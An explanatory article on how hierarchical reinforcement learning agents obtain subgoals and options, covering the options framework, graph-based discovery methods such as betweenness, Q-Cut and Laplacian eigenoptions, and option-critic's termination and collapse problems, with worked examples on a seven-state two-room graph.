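# How hierarchical reinforcement learning finds subgoals, and how far they can be guaranteed or audited

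## What is a subgoal, and what does an agent do with one?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent to pursue a long task through intermediate objectives. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. An ordinary agent, called a flat agent, makes one small decision after another, such as what force to apply to a robot's joint over the next fraction of a second. A hierarchical agent adds an upper layer that makes larger decisions, each of which determines what the agent will do for many steps.

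A subgoal is an intermediate objective that an agent pursues on the way to completing its task. It may be a state of the world to reach, such as standing in a doorway, or a quantity to maximise, such as the number of new places visited. A step in a recipe is similar. As The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out, a recipe that calls for sliced carrots leaves out the knife, the board and the muscle contractions, and the cook fills them in. Sometimes a person writes the agent's list of subgoals. In much of the research, the agent works out its own from experience, so its designers may not know before it runs which subgoals it will pursue.

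### The ordinary decision problem

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent selects an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action.

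A policy is a rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The agent's aim is a policy that brings the largest discounted return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward on the twelfth step counts as 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A policy's value function gives the average return for an agent that starts in a given state and follows that policy. A companion function scores each action in each state.

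Much of the learning consists of improving estimates of these values. The value of a state equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the agent can correct its estimate for one state using its estimate for the following one. Information about a reward at the end of a path therefore spreads backwards along the path, one step at a time in the simplest algorithms. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, argues that this is why flat learning takes so much work, because the paths from start to goal are very long and their length determines how much work is needed.

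### Options

Larger decisions make the path shorter. The usual formal device for a larger decision is the option, which comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option is running;
- a termination function, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

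Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent may start it only where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. While an option runs, its policy selects an action and the environment moves to a new state. The option then either stops, with the probability that the termination function assigns to that state, or repeats the process with another action.

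The definition is deliberately loose enough to include a single elementary action, as an option that lasts exactly one step, so an agent can choose among options and elementary actions in the same way. An option can also stop on a timer, though its ending then depends on how long it has been running as well as on the state. Researchers commonly default to letting options start in any state and stopping them after a fixed number of steps, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025).

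The high-level policy chooses among the options, and the low-level policy selects the elementary actions while an option runs. In the simplest arrangement, call-and-return, the high-level policy picks an option, the option runs until its termination function ends it, and the high-level policy picks again. Sutton and colleagues note that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. An observer therefore has to know which option is running, as well as the state, to tell what the agent will do next.

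### Twelve choices in a row

A small calculation shows what options can and cannot do for a search. Suppose a task consists of 12 successive two-way choices, and the agent receives a reward only if all 12 are right, with no earlier feedback on which choices are good. A flat agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2¹² = 4,096 tries. After 1,000 tries, there is still a 78% chance that it has never received a reward, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from.

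An agent whose options each make four choices in a row still performs 12 elementary actions per try, but it makes only three decisions (at the start, after the fourth choice and after the eighth). Each time, it picks between two options, one of which makes the right four choices, so a random try has a 1 in 8 (2³) chance of success.

The gain comes entirely from which options the agent is given. Four two-way choices allow 16 different sequences, and an agent that could pick any of them at each of the three points would again face 16³ = 4,096 possibilities. The pair of options helps because it excludes 14 of the 16 sequences and keeps the right one. If it excludes the right one at even one point, the agent never succeeds. Options chosen at random don't help on average. If each pair is drawn at random from the 16 sequences, the chance that all three pairs include the right one is 1 in 512. A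 random try then has a 1 in 8 chance of success, so the overall chance is 1 in 4,096, the same as without options.

This effect is weaker when the agent can choose elementary actions as well as options. If it chooses with equal probability among two options and two elementary actions at each of the three points, and between the two elementary actions elsewhere, it succeeds about once in 45 tries when it has all the options it needs. With one of them missing, it succeeds about once in 405 tries. With all three missing, it succeeds once in 32,768 tries, which is one-eighth of the flat agent's rate, because half of its decisions at those points go to options that cannot work.

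A set of options therefore reflects a guess about what the solution looks like, so it matters a lot where the options, and the subgoals behind them, come from.

### Why the upper level is a semi-Markov problem

Every decision in an MDP lasts one step, but an option may last four steps or forty, and the number can vary from one run to the next. The high-level policy therefore faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a generalisation of the MDP in which each decision takes a variable amount of time. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any MDP and any set of options on it, an agent that selects only among those options and runs each to its end faces an SMDP.

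The proof is short. Once option o has started in state s, three things fix what can happen: the option's policy, its termination function and the transition probabilities of the environment. Together they determine

p(s′, k | s, o),

the probability that the option ends in state s′ after k steps. They also determine the average discounted reward that the agent collects along the way:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ],

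where E stands for the average over all the ways the option might unfold. Nothing that happened before the option started enters either quantity. These are the ingredients that an SMDP requires, and the value of a state under the best choice of options follows the familiar pattern:

V(s) = max over o of E[R₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ + γᵏV(s′)].

The only change is that γ is raised to the power k, because k steps have passed. In the twelve-choice task with γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 1, the correct last option is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 when it starts. The correct second option yields no reward itself and is worth 0.9⁴ times as much, and the correct first option is worth 0.9⁴ times as much again, or 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. The value is the same for a flat agent that makes all 12 choices correctly, so grouping steps into options changes the number of decisions without changing the value of the outcome.

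The theorem lets researchers use existing methods with options instead of actions and keep their convergence guarantees. Q-learning, the standard learning algorithm, normally keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. With options, it keeps an estimate for each option in each state and updates it when the option ends. The guarantees require that the set of options stay fixed and that each option run to completion. An agent that is still inventing or revising its options changes the SMDP while it learns to act in it. Klissarov and colleagues note that the SMDP picture no longer holds if the agent may interrupt an option or blend the policies of several.

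Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theory with a grid of four rooms connected by narrow hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it went in a different direction from the one it chose. They gave it eight ready-made options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's hallways. They computed values by sweeping repeatedly over the grid, starting from the goal. When the goal was in a hallway and planning used only single moves, correct values spread outwards one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, they spread one room per sweep, and two sweeps covered the whole grid.

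Then they moved the goal to the middle of a room. Planning with only the hallway options could no longer completely solve the task, because every option ended at a hallway. An agent that learned by trial and error with the same options sometimes reached the goal by chance while crossing the room, but in the long run it did worse than agents that also had the single moves. Planning with both hallway options and single moves came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. The twelve-choice task had the same problem, a missing option, in a more artificial setting.

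### How a subgoal becomes behaviour

The hallway options came with their policies already written. An agent that has to learn an option's policy needs a measure of success, so it turns the subgoal into a subgoal reward, an internal reward for progress on the subgoal that is separate from the task's reward. The agent then trains the low-level policy to maximise the subgoal reward, using the same methods that a flat agent applies to the whole task.

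In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave an option a value of 1 for ending in its target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. An agent that moved entirely at random learned values for all eight hallway options from a single stream of experience, without any reward from the task itself. The learned values were reliably close to the ideal ones. A low-level policy can therefore become competent at its subgoals before anyone knows whether they help with the task.

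Training a separate policy for every subgoal is wasteful when there are many of them, or infinitely many. A goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes both the current state and a subgoal as input, so that experience with one subgoal can improve behaviour on its neighbours. A common recipe appears in a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The high-level policy outputs a subgoal g, the low-level policy acts, and its subgoal reward at each step is the negative distance to the subgoal:

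−‖f(s′) − g‖,

where f translates the new state s′ into the space in which subgoals live. If f reads off a robot's position on a floor plan, a robot at (2, 3) with the subgoal (5, 7) is 5 units away and receives −5. A step that brings it to (3, 4) raises the reward to about −3.6.

How easily a person can interpret a subgoal depends on f. If f picks out coordinates, a person can mark the subgoal on a map. If f is a neural network that the agent has trained, the subgoal is a latent goal, a vector in a learned space that is not guaranteed to correspond to anything a person would recognise. A related term, "skill", refers to a reusable behaviour that the agent calls up by a label or a vector, which need not describe a state.

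A subgoal is an objective, and an option is the behaviour that training produces in pursuit of it, though many authors conflate the two. The option may not fully achieve the subgoal, because the low-level policy maximises its subgoal reward only approximately. An option can also exist without a subgoal, for example when a programmer writes its policy directly.

### Who supplies the subgoals

Early systems relied on people to supply the subgoals. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton described a hierarchy in which "managers" set tasks for "sub-managers" and reward them for carrying these out. They tested it on a maze they had repeatedly divided into quarters by hand. The 1999 paper on the options framework assumed that the subgoals were given and listed their source among the questions that remained poorly understood. In MAXQ, which Dietterich published in 2000, the programmer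 lays out a hierarchy of subtasks, each with a stopping condition and a local reward, and the algorithm learns how to carry them out. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of the programmer's work.

Choosing a subgoal is different from finding one. The managers in the feudal maze learned which task to set in each part of the maze, but they chose from a fixed list: move to the region to the north, south, east or west, or search within the current one. Anyone who knew the list therefore knew every subgoal the system could adopt. Option discovery does not start from a fixed list. Klissarov and colleagues define it as the problem of constructing the set of options, which means that an algorithm must specify all three parts of every option.

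They reduce the many methods for doing so to one loop with four operations:

1. Collect experience. The agent acts with its current options and high-level policy and stores what happens.
2. Specify objectives. From that experience an algorithm proposes subgoals, or revises earlier ones.
3. Learn options. For each subgoal the agent trains a policy and settles where the option may start and when it stops.
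4. Improve the high-level policy. The agent learns when each option is worth choosing for the task at hand.

For a robot that handles objects, the second operation might choose holding an object as a useful subgoal and attach a positive subgoal reward to it. The third would train the grasping movement as an option, and might restrict the option to situations with an object nearby and end it once the grip is secure. In the fourth, the robot would learn when grasping helps with its task. The loop then starts again, and because the robot can now grasp, it gathers experience it could not have had before, which may lead to new subgoals.

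Some methods repeat all four operations of the loop continually. Others finish discovery in a separate phase and then freeze the options, which at least gives people a stable set to examine. The experience may come from the agent's own interaction with the environment or from a recorded dataset. Some methods also use large pretrained models for knowledge of what is worth doing.

People still write the rule that the second operation follows, such as looking for states that many paths pass through, or for behaviours that are easy to tell apart. They don't know in advance what the rule will return in a particular environment.

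### What researchers hope to gain

The optimal policy for an MDP can always be expressed in elementary actions alone, so options never solve a task that would be unsolvable in principle without them. Klissarov and colleagues organise their survey around four benefits that options can offer.

The first is exploration, the search for experience worth learning from. An agent that follows one option for many steps gets further from its starting point than one that picks a random action at every step. It also has fewer combinations to try, as in the example where the number fell from 4,096 to 8.

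Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions contributed to a late reward. In the twelve-choice task, an agent that passes value back one decision per try needs at least 12 successful tries to change its estimate for the first choice, but only three if it uses three options in sequence.

Another benefit is transfer. An agent that has learned to open doors for one task can use that skill in the next. Much of the case for discovery rests on transfer, because finding a problem's structure can take more experience and computation than solving that one problem with a flat agent. The survey calls this a common pitfall. The extra experience and computation are justified mainly if the agent will reuse its options on many tasks or can start from existing knowledge.

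The fourth benefit is interpretability. A person can learn almost nothing from a record of the forces at a robot's joints, but can follow and correct a record that reads "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor". The survey presents this as a possible interface for keeping powerful agents aligned with what people want, but notes that not all hierarchical algorithms produce behaviour of this kind. The stairs example is also easy to interpret because its skills already have names in English. An agent that discovers its own subgoals may find some that people have no words for.

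## Can the layout of the environment show where the subgoals are?

Some researchers find subgoals by looking at how the states of an environment connect. They treat the environment as a graph, in which each state is a node and a link joins two states if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. An algorithm then picks subgoals from the shape of the graph, often without using any information about the task.

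In an example with seven states, A, B and C form one room, and the agent can move directly between any two of them. E, F and G form a second room, connected in the same way. D is the doorway between the rooms, linked to C and E. Most people would pick D as the subgoal. Some algorithms do too, but others pick states at the far ends of the rooms.

### States that many paths share

A bottleneck is a state that many paths between other states must pass through. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, found bottlenecks by comparing an agent's successes with its failures. A state has high diverse density if it appears on successful paths and not on unsuccessful ones. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the algorithm calculates the fraction of each path that the agent spent in the state. It multiplies together the fractions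 for the successful paths, then multiplies the result by one minus the fraction for each unsuccessful path. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

Suppose the goal is G and the agent has succeeded twice, by the paths A–C–D–E–G and B–C–D–E–G, and failed once, by the path A–B–C–A–B. D scores 1/5 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.04. C scores 1/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.032, because it also appears on the failed path. A and B score 0, because each is missing from one of the successful paths. E also scores 0.04, so these three paths are not enough to tell the doorway, D, from the first state beyond it, E.

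This method cannot find any subgoals until the agent has completed the task at least once, and it typically needs many successes. It also misses any bottleneck that is not on the way to the goal. Stolle and Precup addressed this second problem in 2002 by collecting paths from many tasks with different starts and goals, but the agent then has to solve many tasks before it gets its first subgoal.

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, used the connections between states instead of the record of successes. Their algorithm runs alongside ordinary Q-learning:

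1. The agent records every transition it makes and builds a graph from them. Each link gets a capacity, which is the share of the agent's departures from the first state that went to the second.
2. The algorithm chooses a source state and a target state, and finds the minimum cut between them. This is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal would leave no path from source to target.
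3. It scores the cut by multiplying the number of states on one side by the number on the other and dividing by the number of links cut. A good cut separates two large regions with few links.
4. If the score is high enough, the states just beyond the cut become subgoals. The agent learns an option for reaching each one by replaying its recorded experience with an artificial reward at the subgoal.

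In the seven-state graph, a randomly wandering agent leaves C by each of its three links equally often, so the link from C to D has a capacity of 1/3. The link from D to E has a capacity of 1/2. The lowest-capacity cut separating A from G is therefore between C and D, which makes D the subgoal. This cut scores 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, whereas cutting off A alone would score 1 × 6 / 2 = 3.

Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut on a maze of two rooms joined by a passage. The agent started at a random place in the left room, moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time, and received a reward only at a goal in the right room. The algorithm looked for a cut every 1,000 steps. Over 50 runs, the average number of steps to the goal fell noticeably within 2 to 3 episodes and was close to the best possible after 20 to 30. They report that diverse density took about 25 episodes to produce a significant improvement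 in the same maze. The comparison slightly favors Q-Cut because the experimenters always chose a state in the left room as the source and the goal as the target. They acknowledge that the choice of source and target depends on the task.

A single cut works less well when there are many rooms, so Menache and colleagues also tried a version that divides the graph at each bottleneck it finds and then searches each part separately. In a maze of six rooms, the agent found its first bottleneck on average halfway through the first episode, before it knew where the goal was.

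Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between so many starting points and destinations, and that cutting a graph detects this only indirectly. They measure it directly. The betweenness of a state v is

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t),

where the sum covers all pairs of other states, σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. The weight w(s, t) can give more importance to pairs that matter for the agent's rewards. A state becomes a subgoal if its betweenness is higher than that of its immediate neighbours.

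With equal weights, and counting each pair once, D has a betweenness of 9 because it lies between each of the three states in one room and each of the three in the other. C has 8 because it lies between A and B on one side and D, E, F and G on the other. E also has 8, and the rest have 0. D is the only peak, so it is the only subgoal.

Larger rooms can change this result. If each room has n states, the doorway lies between n² pairs of states. The state beside it lies between n² − 1 pairs, since its room has n − 1 other states and n + 1 states lie beyond it. Its score also counts any shortest paths within its room that pass through it. The seven-state graph has no such paths, but an open grid does, and they can raise the neighboring state's score above the doorway's. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, scores peaked at the two squares beside the doorway, each slightly higher than the doorway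 itself.

To test whether these particular subgoals mattered, Şimşek and Barto compared three agents. One had only elementary actions, another also had options for reaching the betweenness peaks, and the third had the same number of options aimed at random states. In three environments, each agent had to reach 100 randomly chosen goals one after another. The agent with betweenness options did much better than the one with only elementary actions. Random options sometimes helped too, but much less.

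The measure also works where there are no rooms. In noughts and crosses, when only paths ending in a win were given weight, the highest-scoring position was one from which the agent could set up a fork, or two threats to win at once. Şimşek and Barto say that methods based on cutting the graph fail in this game because there are no two dense regions to separate.

### What the graph Laplacian measures

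A second family of methods starts from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entries are the number of links each state has, and its other entries are −1 where two states are linked and 0 where they are not. Multiplying this matrix by a list of numbers, one per state, gives for each state the sum of the differences between its number and each neighbour's.

An eigenvector of the Laplacian is a list for which each of these sums is the same multiple of the state's own number. That multiple is the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number, which says nothing about the layout. The second eigenvector is the smoothest list that still varies, in the sense that neighbouring states have numbers as close together as possible. In the seven-state graph it is about

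(1, 1, 0.73, 0, −0.73, −1, −1)

for states A to G, with an eigenvalue of about 0.27. State A shows how the definition works. Its differences from B and C are 0 and 0.27, which add up to 0.27 × 1.

The numbers hardly change within a room but change quickly around the doorway. Ordered by these numbers, the states form a line with one room at each end and D in the middle. The second eigenvalue, known as the algebraic connectivity, is low when a graph has a narrow passage like this one and rises as the graph becomes better connected. Some researchers used the eigenvector to locate the bottleneck, while others made more use of the states at its two ends.

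### Subgoals at the far ends

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector into a subgoal reward. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s),

where e(s) is the eigenvector's value at s. They call the resulting option an eigenoption. It ends when the agent can't gain any more of this reward, and the agent can start it anywhere that a gain is still possible.

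An agent that starts at G and walks through E, D and C to A receives rewards of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27, or 2 in total. It passes through D without stopping. At A or B it can gain no more reward, so the option ends there. Reversing the signs of the eigenvector gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the algorithm also creates an option that heads for F or G. The agent learns both options easily because almost every move brings a positive or negative reward, whereas a subgoal reward given only at a doorway provides no guidance until the agent gets there.

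Later eigenvectors vary over shorter distances and give options with other destinations. In the seven-state graph, the third one peaks at the doorway:

| State | Betweenness | Second eigenvector | Third eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |
| C | 8 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 8 | −0.73 | 0.21 |
| F | 0 | −1 | −0.35 |
| G | 0 | −1 | −0.35 |

The algorithm finds D, but only after it has found the far ends. Similarly, in the four-room grid, the first eigenoption to end at a doorway was the fifth. Machado and colleagues used a rescaled version of the Laplacian, which changes C's value in the second eigenvector from 0.73 to 0.93 but leaves the ends in the same places.

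They also argue that doorways are poor subgoals for exploration. Options that lead to doorways make planning faster, but an agent that picks at random among its options and elementary actions keeps returning to the doorway. Suppose an agent in the seven-state graph is looking for G and chooses with equal probability among its moves and an option that takes it to D. The option shortens the average search from 26.7 moves to 20.2 if the agent starts at A, but lengthens it from 8.7 moves to 12.2 if the agent starts at E, right next to G.

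Machado and colleagues measured this effect as diffusion time, the average number of steps a random agent needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. In the four rooms, adding only doorway options increased diffusion time. Adding the first few eigenoptions also increased it, for much the same reason, but adding enough of them reduced it to well below its original value.

Learning followed the same pattern. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner within 100 steps. It trained for 250 episodes in an open 10 × 10 grid and in an I-shaped maze, and for 500 episodes in the four rooms. On average over 100 trials, most sets of eigenoptions improved the agent's results, a few small sets made them worse, and 64 options gave the best results. The open grid has only 100 states, so 64 options are too many to serve as a short list of landmarks that a person could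 check at a glance.

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, set out to get more exploration from fewer options. The cover time is the number of steps a random agent takes to visit every state. It is very hard to minimise directly, so they raise the algebraic connectivity instead, which lowers an upper bound on the expected cover time. Their covering options come from a simple loop:

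1. Compute the second eigenvector of the graph.
2. Find the states with the highest and lowest values, and create two options, one leading from the first state to the second and one leading back.
3. Add a link between the two states to the graph, and repeat until there are enough options.

In the seven-state graph, A and B tie for the highest value and F and G tie for the lowest, so the algorithm may choose any of four pairs. If it links B and F, the algebraic connectivity rises from 0.27 to about 0.79. The second eigenvector of the new graph has its extreme values at A and G, so the next pair of options links them, raising the connectivity to about 1.59. The link between B and F counts as one step, although an agent that follows the option still makes four moves through C, D and E. The cover time of the graph with the added links therefore measures the number of decisions the agent makes,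 which can be far smaller than the number of moves.

Recomputing the eigenvector each time is the main difference from eigenoptions, which all come from the original graph. Jinnai and colleagues compared the two methods in the four rooms, with complete knowledge of the graph and eight options each:

| Options added | Algebraic connectivity | Expected cover time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 1,094.8 |
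| Eigenoptions | 0.054 | 695.9 |
| Covering options | 0.065 | 672.0 |

Covering options and eigenoptions both helped a lot, and the gap between them is only about 3%. To keep the comparison simple, Jinnai and colleagues modified the original eigenoptions, restricting each one to a single starting state and a single end state. When they trained agents by Q-learning in six environments, covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions, but each result is an average of only five runs.

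### When the agent has to draw the map itself

If the graph is complete and the rule is fixed, anyone can work out the subgoals before the agent runs, as the seven-state example shows. In practice, the agent usually has to build the graph from its own experience, so the subgoals depend on where it has been. Suppose it has visited only A, B, C and D. The second eigenvector of this smaller graph is (1, 1, 0, −2), so the doorway, D, is a far end, and an eigenoption leads straight to it. Once the agent has explored the second room, the far end moves to F and G.

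The survey by Klissarov and colleagues describes methods that use this shift. They start with the region the agent knows and build options that lead to its edges. The agent uses these options to reach new territory, from which the methods compute the next set of options. *Representation-driven Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, 2025) describes the same process as a cycle in which the new experience also improves the agent's representation of its environment.

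Jinnai and colleagues tried a version that discovers options while the agent learns its task. In a large maze, the agent added four options every 10,000 steps, up to a total of 32. It reliably found the goal, while an agent with only elementary actions never did.

Bottleneck methods can also work from partial maps. Şimşek and Barto's agent builds many small graphs from short stretches of experience and finds the betweenness peaks in each. A state becomes a subgoal if it appears in enough of these graphs and is a peak in a large enough share of them. In a grid where the penalty for crossing some squares was 100 times that for others, the agent found the low-penalty gaps between high-penalty regions. Earlier methods that used only the connections between squares found almost no subgoals there, and the few they found were in random places.

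Another way to handle a large graph is to group its states into clusters and build options that move the agent from one cluster to another. Klissarov and colleagues highlight a 2023 method by Evans and Şimşek that chooses clusters by modularity, a score that is high when most links fall within clusters rather than between them. The method produces a hierarchy of options with several levels, each on a different timescale, so an agent might have options for crossing a room and longer ones for crossing a building. In the seven-state graph, modularity is highest with two clusters, and D fits equally well in either.

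All of these methods depend on recognising a state when the agent returns to it, which is a problem if the agent sees the world through a camera and hardly ever receives the same image twice. Spectral methods, which use eigenvectors, have handled this better than bottleneck methods. Machado and colleagues found that they did not need the graph. Their agent stores each new kind of transition as the difference between two successive observations, and a standard matrix calculation then extracts the eigenvectors from these differences. The eigenvectors are exact if each state has its own entry and the agent has stored every transition once.

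Machado and colleagues applied this to Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as the observation, which gave 1,024 options per game. Because their sample was so incomplete, they could no longer assume that the smallest eigenvalues gave the best options, so they examined all of them. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points, close to the best learning algorithms of the time, although its subgoal reward did not depend on the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some options led to staircases, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals that other researchers had written by hand for the game. Machado and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, and people could interpret the options only after somebody had watched them run.

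Later work trains a neural network to estimate the eigenvector's value directly from an observation. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) traces a series of such methods to a technique from 2019 for approximating the eigenvectors from samples. One of them extends covering options to environments with infinitely many states, and *Multi-agent Deep Covering Skill Discovery* (2022) gives its training objective. The network f should minimise an expression that simplifies to

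½ E[(f(s) − f(s′))²] + η [(E[f²] − 1)² + 2(E[f])²].

The first average is over observed transitions from s to s′, and it pushes the network to give similar values to states that follow one another. A network that gave every state the same value would minimize this average, so the second part, weighted by η, keeps the average value near 0 and the average square near 1. The option ends wherever f falls below a chosen percentile of the values seen so far. Its subgoal is therefore a region defined only by the network's output, and a person can't mark it on a map without running the network on many states.

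Klissarov and colleagues report that options of this kind now work in continuous control, three-dimensional navigation and Atari games. But they note that most of the training objectives assume the agent can sample every part of the environment equally often, which an agent that needs help exploring can't do. They also note that neural networks give unreliable estimates of the subgoal reward still to come, so designers often let the option stop with a fixed probability at each step instead of at the peak. Such an option gives the agent a direction to travel in but no particular place to stop.

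An agent can also find subgoals using the successor representation, whose eigenvectors are equivalent to those of the Laplacian, according to the survey. For every pair of states, this representation records how often an agent that starts in the first can expect to visit the second, with later visits counting for less. States from which the agent tends to go to the same places have similar records. The agent can update these records after every step, much as it updates its estimates of value, so it can continually revise its subgoals without storing a graph.

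The standard Laplacian assumes that the agent can reverse every move, but a robot that can drop off a ledge may not be able to climb back up. According to the survey, Theophilou and Şimşek showed in 2025 that adding counts of the agent's visits to each state to the graph improves exploration in small environments and handles one-way moves better.

Tse and colleagues, also in 2025, questioned whether the layout alone should determine the subgoals. A graph that leaves out rewards doesn't distinguish a hazardous corridor from a safe one, so an eigenoption may lead through the hazardous one. They used a representation in which both rewards and transitions affect how close two states are, and the options it produced behaved differently around regions of negative reward. In 2026, Tse and Machado proposed a way to estimate the main eigenvector of this representation with a neural network.

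## Can the reward of the task produce subgoals by itself?

Most of the graph methods find subgoals independently of the task. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, which instead learns options from the task's reward alone. The designer chooses only the number of options. Nobody supplies subgoals or subgoal rewards, and the algorithm doesn't construct them. If an option reliably stops at a doorway, an observer may call the doorway its subgoal, but the agent has no separate objective that refers to the doorway.

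### Two gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters so that the return rises fastest. Option-critic uses one gradient for the options' policies and another for their termination functions. Both depend on three estimates of future return:

- Q(s, o), the return the agent can expect in state s while option o is running;
- Q(s, o, a), the same return if the option's next action is a;
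- V(s), the return it can expect if the high-level policy chooses an option afresh in s.

The gradient for an option's policy π, with parameters θ, is

E[∂ log π(a | s, o)/∂θ × Q(s, o, a)].

Training makes actions within an option more likely when they lead to higher returns. These returns include rewards received after the option ends, so each option is trained to improve performance on the whole task. Training an option on its own subgoal reward would leave out those later consequences.

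The gradient for the termination function β, with parameters ϑ, is

E[−∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ × A(s′, o)], where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′).

A is the advantage of continuing with the current option over choosing again. Training makes the option less likely to stop in states where A is positive and more likely to stop where it is negative.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms with the goal in a doorway, then moved the goal to a random place in another room after 1,000 episodes. Over 350 runs, agents with four or eight options initially learned about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Their options were more likely to stop near doorways, although the method did not specify doorways as subgoals. In three of four Atari games, agents with eight options beat the published results of DQN, a flat agent. When an agent had only two options in the submarine game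 *Seaquest*, one specialised in going up and the other in going down.

### Why options shrink

Bacon and colleagues also found that options became shorter as training went on. Suppose three options are worth 0.81, 0.80 and 0.75 in some state. If the high-level policy always picks the best one, V is 0.81 and the advantages are 0, −0.01 and −0.06. More generally,

V(s) = max over o of Q(s, o), so A(s, o) ≤ 0 for every option.

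Training can therefore raise an option's termination probability or leave it alone, but can never lower it.

Even the best option, which has an advantage of 0, can become more likely to terminate, because the agent's estimates fluctuate while it learns. If two options are equally good, each will sometimes look worse than the other, and its termination probability will rise when it does. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that this noise can be enough to make an option stop.

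Even with perfect estimates, the task's return gives an agent no reason to prefer a long option. An agent that stops after every step can always pick the same option again, so it loses no return by stopping, and it gains whenever another option has become better. The result is a degenerate option, which lasts a single step and so doesn't divide the task into parts.

Liu and Jing (2026) prove a version of this result in *When Do Options Help?*. They study the rule that the termination gradient leads towards, which lets an option continue only if it is worth strictly more than choosing again. If the rule and the high-level policy use the same values, no option meets this condition, so the agent chooses again at every step.

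In practice, the high-level policy also explores by trying options that don't currently look best. The termination rule can block this exploration by keeping the agent in its current option. Liu and Jing construct a problem with two options, each with two actions, where an agent using the rule loses at least (T − 2)/64 in reward over T steps, compared with the best possible choices. An agent that ends its option at every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2. After a million steps, the agent using the rule has lost at least 15,600, compared with at most 890 for the other agent. In another problem they construct, the rule helps because it stops the agent from exploring an option that is worse.

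### When one option takes over

Training can also go wrong in the opposite way, with one option controlling the whole episode. In the basic algorithm, only the running option learns from what happens. *Flexible Option Learning* (Klissarov and Precup, 2021) describes a likely "rich-get-richer" effect, in which an option that has had some training looks better than the untrained ones, so the agent picks it more often and trains it further, and the others may never catch up.

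The termination gradient can add to this effect if the high-level policy does not always pick the best option. If it picks each of the three options above with equal probability, V is their average, 0.787, and the best option has an advantage of 0.023. Training then makes that option less likely to stop. If the same option is best in every state, it may eventually run for the entire episode.

A dominant option can also stop at every step and be picked again each time. Its termination function then looks completely different, but the behaviour is the same: one policy chooses every action, so the agent is in effect flat. Someone who checks only how often options stop, or only which option is active, could therefore miss a failure. Methods that learn options inside sequence models, such as language models, need safeguards against the same problems.

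### What the extra options were doing

An agent with more options learns faster in the four rooms, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that longer courses of action help. Liu and Jing tested that explanation by forcing every option to stop after one step. In one version of the task, each move cost 1 and an episode ended after at most 1,000 moves. They calculated the expected number of moves to the goal after training, averaged over 350 runs:

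| Number of options | Learned termination | Stopping at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The agent was about eight times faster with eight options than with one, even when no option lasted longer than a step. With the original reward, given only at the goal, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11% to 37% with eight.

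Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns. With the original settings, an action that looks just 0.032 better than average on its first try gets a probability above 99.9% after a single update, so the agent then hardly ever tries the alternatives. In one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the extra options worked as backups for one another, so the share of states where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

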